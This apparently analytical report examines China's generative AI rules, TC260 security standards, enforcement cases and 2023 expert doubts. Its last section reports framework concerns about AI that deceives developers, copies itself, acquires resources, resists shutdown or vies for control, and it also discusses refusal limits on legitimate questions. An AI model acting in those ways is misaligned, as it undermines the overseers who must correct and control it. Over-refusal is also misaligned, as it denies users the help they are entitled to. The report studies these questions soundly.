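A company in Sichuan ran a small app inside WeChat for AI chat and image generation. It had no visible or hidden labels on its content and had not completed the assessment. The regulator ordered the app offline.

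The other company, in Jiangsu, ran two websites that passed users' questions to other companies' models, and it had not completed the assessment either. The regulator warned the company, ordered it to correct the problem, and took measures against the staff responsible. HexCode concludes that a company can't assume its model supplier has met all the legal duties, but adds that not every product built on someone else's model necessarily needs its own assessment.

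According to HexCode's summary, the legal basis in both cases was a set of regulations, including the rules on security assessments for services that can influence public opinion. The summary mentions no TC260 standard, though both lists of violations end with "other applicable rules". In a privacy case in the same batch, the regulator fined a real estate company in Chongqing under the privacy statute and other rules for collecting more than 5,000 pieces of facial information without separate consent. The summary doesn't mention the Specification in that case either.

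These cases are good evidence that companies can get into trouble for skipping the assessment, but none involved a company punished for doing the assessment and missing one of TC260's pass rates. A company with a poor score is more likely to face consequences during filing, when the CAC can delay its launch without announcing a penalty.

The totals from enforcement campaigns are much larger but less relevant. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors. These totals don't distinguish breaches of the labeling rules or missing assessments from other violations.

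Qian notes that provincial CAC offices also differ in how rigorously they assess services, so the same standard may be enforced more strictly in one province than in another.

CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the page introducing its translation of the 2025 standard, says it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter measures when AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. The page gives no examples of companies ignoring the standard, so this is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a company that spends weeks checking its data may lose users to one that doesn't.

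The doubt is stronger for clauses that are harder to check. With a test account, an official can ask a chatbot 300 questions and count the refusals. Checking whether a company had a legal basis for all the personal information in its training data is much harder, and officials have to rely heavily on the company's own records. Xinhua reports that, according to the CAC, services including Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot have tightened their review of training content, but it doesn't say how much they removed or how the regulator checked.

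## Did the standards settle the doubts that DigiChina's contributors raised in 2023?

DigiChina published its forum on the draft Measures on 19 April 2023, eight days after the CAC released the draft and while public comment was still open. Webster asked how the rules would affect China's AI market, whether companies could comply and still offer compelling services, and what the draft added to existing regulation. Ten specialists replied in nine signed comments. Four of their doubts were specific enough to check against what the CAC and TC260 wrote later.

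### What the CAC changed

The CAC finished the Interim Measures within three months of the draft, and the final text was mostly milder. It exempted research, narrowed the security assessment, and dropped or loosened several smaller duties.

| Subject | Draft Measures | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model produces prohibited content | retrain it within three months | correct it, with no fixed deadline, and report to the authorities |
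| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that other laws don't cover | no separate fine |
| Users' identity | users must give their real identity | no such clause |
| Profiling users from what they type | banned | no specific ban |
| Overreliance and addiction | protect all users | protect minors |

The duty to report to the authorities was new, so not every change favored companies. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, link the lighter duties to feedback from the public consultation. They also see a shift in priorities, because the final text cites China's law on promoting scientific progress and puts more weight on developing the industry. They cite Liming Wang, a Chinese legal scholar who argued that the greatest danger for China was falling behind technologically. A notice for a seminar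 by Matt Sheehan at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the relaxed rules to the same worry.

### Would Chinese developers run short of data?

Helen Toner's main concern was Article 7 of the draft. In Huang and colleagues' translation, companies had to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" and keep out anything that infringed intellectual property. Developers collect much of their data from the internet in bulk, and its copyright status is often unclear. Toner thought the rule might push Chinese teams to build better filters, perhaps even giving them an advantage. But she thought they would more likely struggle to assemble the enormous datasets they needed to keep pace with foreign competitors.

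The CAC then dropped the guarantee. Article 7 of the Interim Measures, in AGORA's text, requires companies only to "employ effective measures" to improve their data. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (Pi, 2024) describes this as a change from obligations to guidelines. That slightly overstates the change, since companies must still take the measures.

TC260 set numerical requirements for part of this duty, but they mostly don't measure accuracy. Its limits on training data count items that contain any of the 31 listed risks, so a harmless factual error usually doesn't count toward them. Truthfulness and objectivity appear mainly in the rules for annotators, which set no pass rate for them.

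The 2024 Basic Requirements, in CSET's translation, banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies, which could have reduced the supply of training data considerably. Seaton Huang, another contributor to the forum, had expected companies either to train on "pre-firewalled" information or to use human feedback to steer their models away from certain answers. The data chapter of the 2025 national standard, in the Standardization Administration of China's text, no longer has this ban, although companies must still filter out illegal content.

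Chinese developers evidently found enough data to build many capable models, so the shortage Toner feared doesn't seem to have stopped them. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) write that Chinese developers have rapidly spread open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and describe China's footprint in AI development as massive. But Toner was forecasting the effects of the draft, and the CAC removed the wording that worried her most, so the developers' success doesn't fully test her forecast. Chinese models might also have been even better with fewer restrictions.

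Caroline Meinhardt, a former DigiChina student editor, questioned how companies could keep collecting web pages in bulk if they needed consent for the personal information in them. This related doubt is harder to dismiss, since the 2025 standard's zero-tolerance check on personal information makes bulk collection more difficult, at least on paper.

### What counts as accurate?

Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be "true and accurate". Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, objected that language models learn patterns in text and have no built-in way to check whether a statement is true, so companies would have to spend heavily on checking data and answers. Chen also objected that the draft didn't define truth. Chen asked, for example, whether an answer had to be complete to be true, since a partial answer can mislead as badly as a false one.

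The Interim Measures replaced the requirement with a duty to take effective measures to increase "the accuracy and reliability of generated content", depending on the type of service. This addressed Chen's first objection, because a company no longer breaks the rule whenever its chatbot makes a mistake. It did less to address the second, since Zou and Zhang list the meaning of "accuracy and reliability" among the points that later rules or standards would have to settle.

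TC260 did separate accuracy from reliability. Accuracy includes agreeing with science and "mainstream perception" and responding to what the user intended. Reliability means giving answers in a sensible format with more useful content. An incomplete answer could therefore count as unreliable even if everything in it is correct, which partly answers Chen's question. But "mainstream perception" is a poor definition of truth where the mainstream view is wrong, or where the state limits what people can publish.

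The 2025 standard has no separate accuracy score. The assessor checks that the company has written requirements and technical measures for improving accuracy. Grossly inaccurate content is one of the 31 risks, but only for services with higher safety needs. Suppose a medical chatbot has a bank of 2,000 test questions, including the minimum of 20 on gross inaccuracy. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 10 of these. The chatbot needs 90% to pass, and it could get all 10 badly wrong and lose only one percentage point. Spreading "false and harmful information" is a separate risk with at least 50 questions, but that category concerns prohibited content more than everyday mistakes.

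A company can therefore comply with the accuracy rule without showing how often its model is right. Chen's objection helps explain why TC260 might have chosen this approach, since checking that a company is trying to reduce errors is much easier than defining truth for every possible question.

### Can censors control a chatbot?

Paul Triolo, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that "the keyword-based approach for censorship will not work with generative AI models." China's older system could block websites and search for forbidden terms, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question. He expected the CAC to make companies responsible for "political alignment", which they would achieve through training data, human feedback and guardrails on sensitive topics. He also doubted that the CAC's content regulators had the technical skill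 to monitor and evaluate AI models.

The Interim Measures kept the political content rules largely intact, and TC260 then specified much of what Triolo had predicted, including safety as a goal of training. Triolo was right that keywords alone wouldn't be enough, but keyword libraries remain a substantial part of the system alongside newer methods. They are especially important for models that run on a user's own device, where the 2025 standard lists them as a way to review the output.

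He also warned that heavy guardrails could make answers predictable and dull. TC260's limit on refusing legitimate questions addresses part of this problem, but an evasive or formulaic answer could still pass because the test measures refusals, not how informative the answers are.

It is harder to say how often Chinese chatbots refuse political questions. TC260's refusal limits are targets, and each company writes its own test questions. Companies' duties to inform users don't include publishing their scores. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) reports that some chatbots had become more open by April 2025, but this remark alone doesn't establish a trend in China. Researchers could measure refusals better by asking Chinese and foreign models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then rephrasing them. They could also count misleading answers separately,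 because a model that repeats an official position hasn't refused.

The standards eased the CAC's capacity problem by moving much of the testing to companies. The CAC has processed hundreds of filings this way, which is good evidence that the system can handle a large volume. It does little to show that officials can find faults a company has missed or hidden.

### Who is responsible for a model behind an API?

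Toner's other doubt was about Article 5 of the draft, which made a company that offers a model through a programming interface (API) responsible for everything the model produces. Toner, who disclosed that she sat on the board of OpenAI, called the rule "appealingly simple" but expected practical problems. The developer would be liable even for harm that came from how a client designed its app or restricted its users.

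The CAC kept its basic position when it changed the wording. The new text moved APIs into the definition of a provider, and Article 9 makes all providers responsible as producers of content. Zou and Zhang point out that a company building a foundation model has the same obligations as one building an app on top of it. They partly defend this, because developers shape the content through training. But they propose giving foundation model developers more room to experiment, supervising apps more closely, and exempting providers from liability in some circumstances.

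Pi describes the same problem from the client's side. A company that builds a public app on someone else's model counts as a provider, so it must take steps against discrimination when choosing training data and designing the algorithm, even though it may have no access to either. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes and other synthetic media, distinguish between companies that offer a service and those that supply the technology behind it, but the Interim Measures do not.

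TC260 didn't restore it. Both the 2024 and 2025 texts define a provider as anyone offering a service through an interactive or programmable interface. The 2024 text required services to use filed foundation models, which gave app builders some assurance about their supplier, but the 2025 standard no longer includes that rule. For APIs, the standard mainly requires developers to document information such as the model's limitations and suitable uses.

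In practice, the CAC treats developers and their clients somewhat differently, since products that call a filed model can go through local registration. But Toner's doubt is still largely unresolved, because she asked whether the developer is liable for a client's mistakes, and the Jiangsu enforcement case of September 2026 concerned only the client's own duties.

### Did old tools make the CAC faster?

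Matt Sheehan's comment was more favorable to the CAC. He noted that the draft covered almost the same technologies as the deep synthesis rules, which had taken effect only in January 2023. Regulators had written those rules with deepfakes in mind, and ChatGPT's success forced them to think about text. Sheehan called this a "whack-a-mole" problem, because a regulator that writes separate rules for each application needs new ones whenever the technology changes. But he argued that the CAC could respond quickly by reusing tools such as the algorithm filing system, which was created for recommendation algorithms.

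The filing system supports his argument well. Pi reports that Baidu fully opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public in September 2023 after filing and receiving approval. According to CSET, TC260 did not publish the first draft of its security requirements until 11 October. The CAC could therefore approve a major chatbot before it had even a draft of the detailed tests.

TC260 issued some documents faster than others. Its practice guide on labeling AI-generated content came out on 25 August 2023, ten days after the Interim Measures took effect. Zou and Zhang see such voluntary guides as a way for regulators to test a rule before making it mandatory, as later happened with labeling. TC260 didn't issue the basic security requirements until February 2024, and the national standard didn't take effect until November 2025, more than two years after the regulation it supports. That delay mattered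 less than the dates suggest, because companies could use the 2024 document in the meantime.

TC260 also reused older material. The 2024 document takes its definition of "illegal and unhealthy information" from a regulation on online content that took effect in 2020. That regulation lists 11 types of illegal information and 9 types of unhealthy information. Much of the list of 31 risks follows Article 4 of the Interim Measures. Reusing this material saved time, but it also meant that TC260 based tests for a new technology on the priorities of older internet regulation.

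### What kind of safety?

TC260 takes a much broader view of AI risk in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which it released on 15 September 2025 with China's national computer emergency response center. According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework covers nearly thirty risks, including job losses, the misuse of open-source models and help with making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a passage on AI that might one day copy itself, acquire resources and end up "vying with humanity for control".

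The framework also recommends that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training, that humans have the final say at critical stages, and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Some of the advice is thin. For flaws that spread from one open-source model to others, for example, Sheehan and Singer found only a call for stronger assessment.

The 2025 national standard tests for little of this. None of its 31 risks specifically concerns a model that deceives its developers, copies itself or resists shutdown. Testers could ask about weapons under terrorism or other prohibited content, but no test measures whether a model knows enough to help someone build a weapon. A chatbot could meet every required pass rate and still have the dangerous abilities that the framework describes.

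China issued the standard five months before Framework 2.0, but timing is only a partial explanation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the framework's first version, from September 2024, already mentioned weapons knowledge and AI beyond human control. The drafters probably knew about these risks too. Hong Yanqing and Wang Yingchun, two experts who praised the new framework's attention to them, share their names with drafters of the 2024 document and the 2025 standard respectively. A better explanation is that the standard supports a regulation that focuses mainly on public content. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

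They do expect parts of the framework to become technical standards, and probably faster than similar guidance would in the United States. TC260 has begun with risk grading. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal grading standard.

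Tests for loss of control will be harder to write. Sheehan and Singer describe the science of safety evaluation as immature everywhere, and say China lags behind the United States in evaluating the most serious risks. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in the Chinese literature. An assessor can count how many of 300 questions a chatbot refuses, but TC260 would have to decide what counts as loss of control before anyone could test for it.
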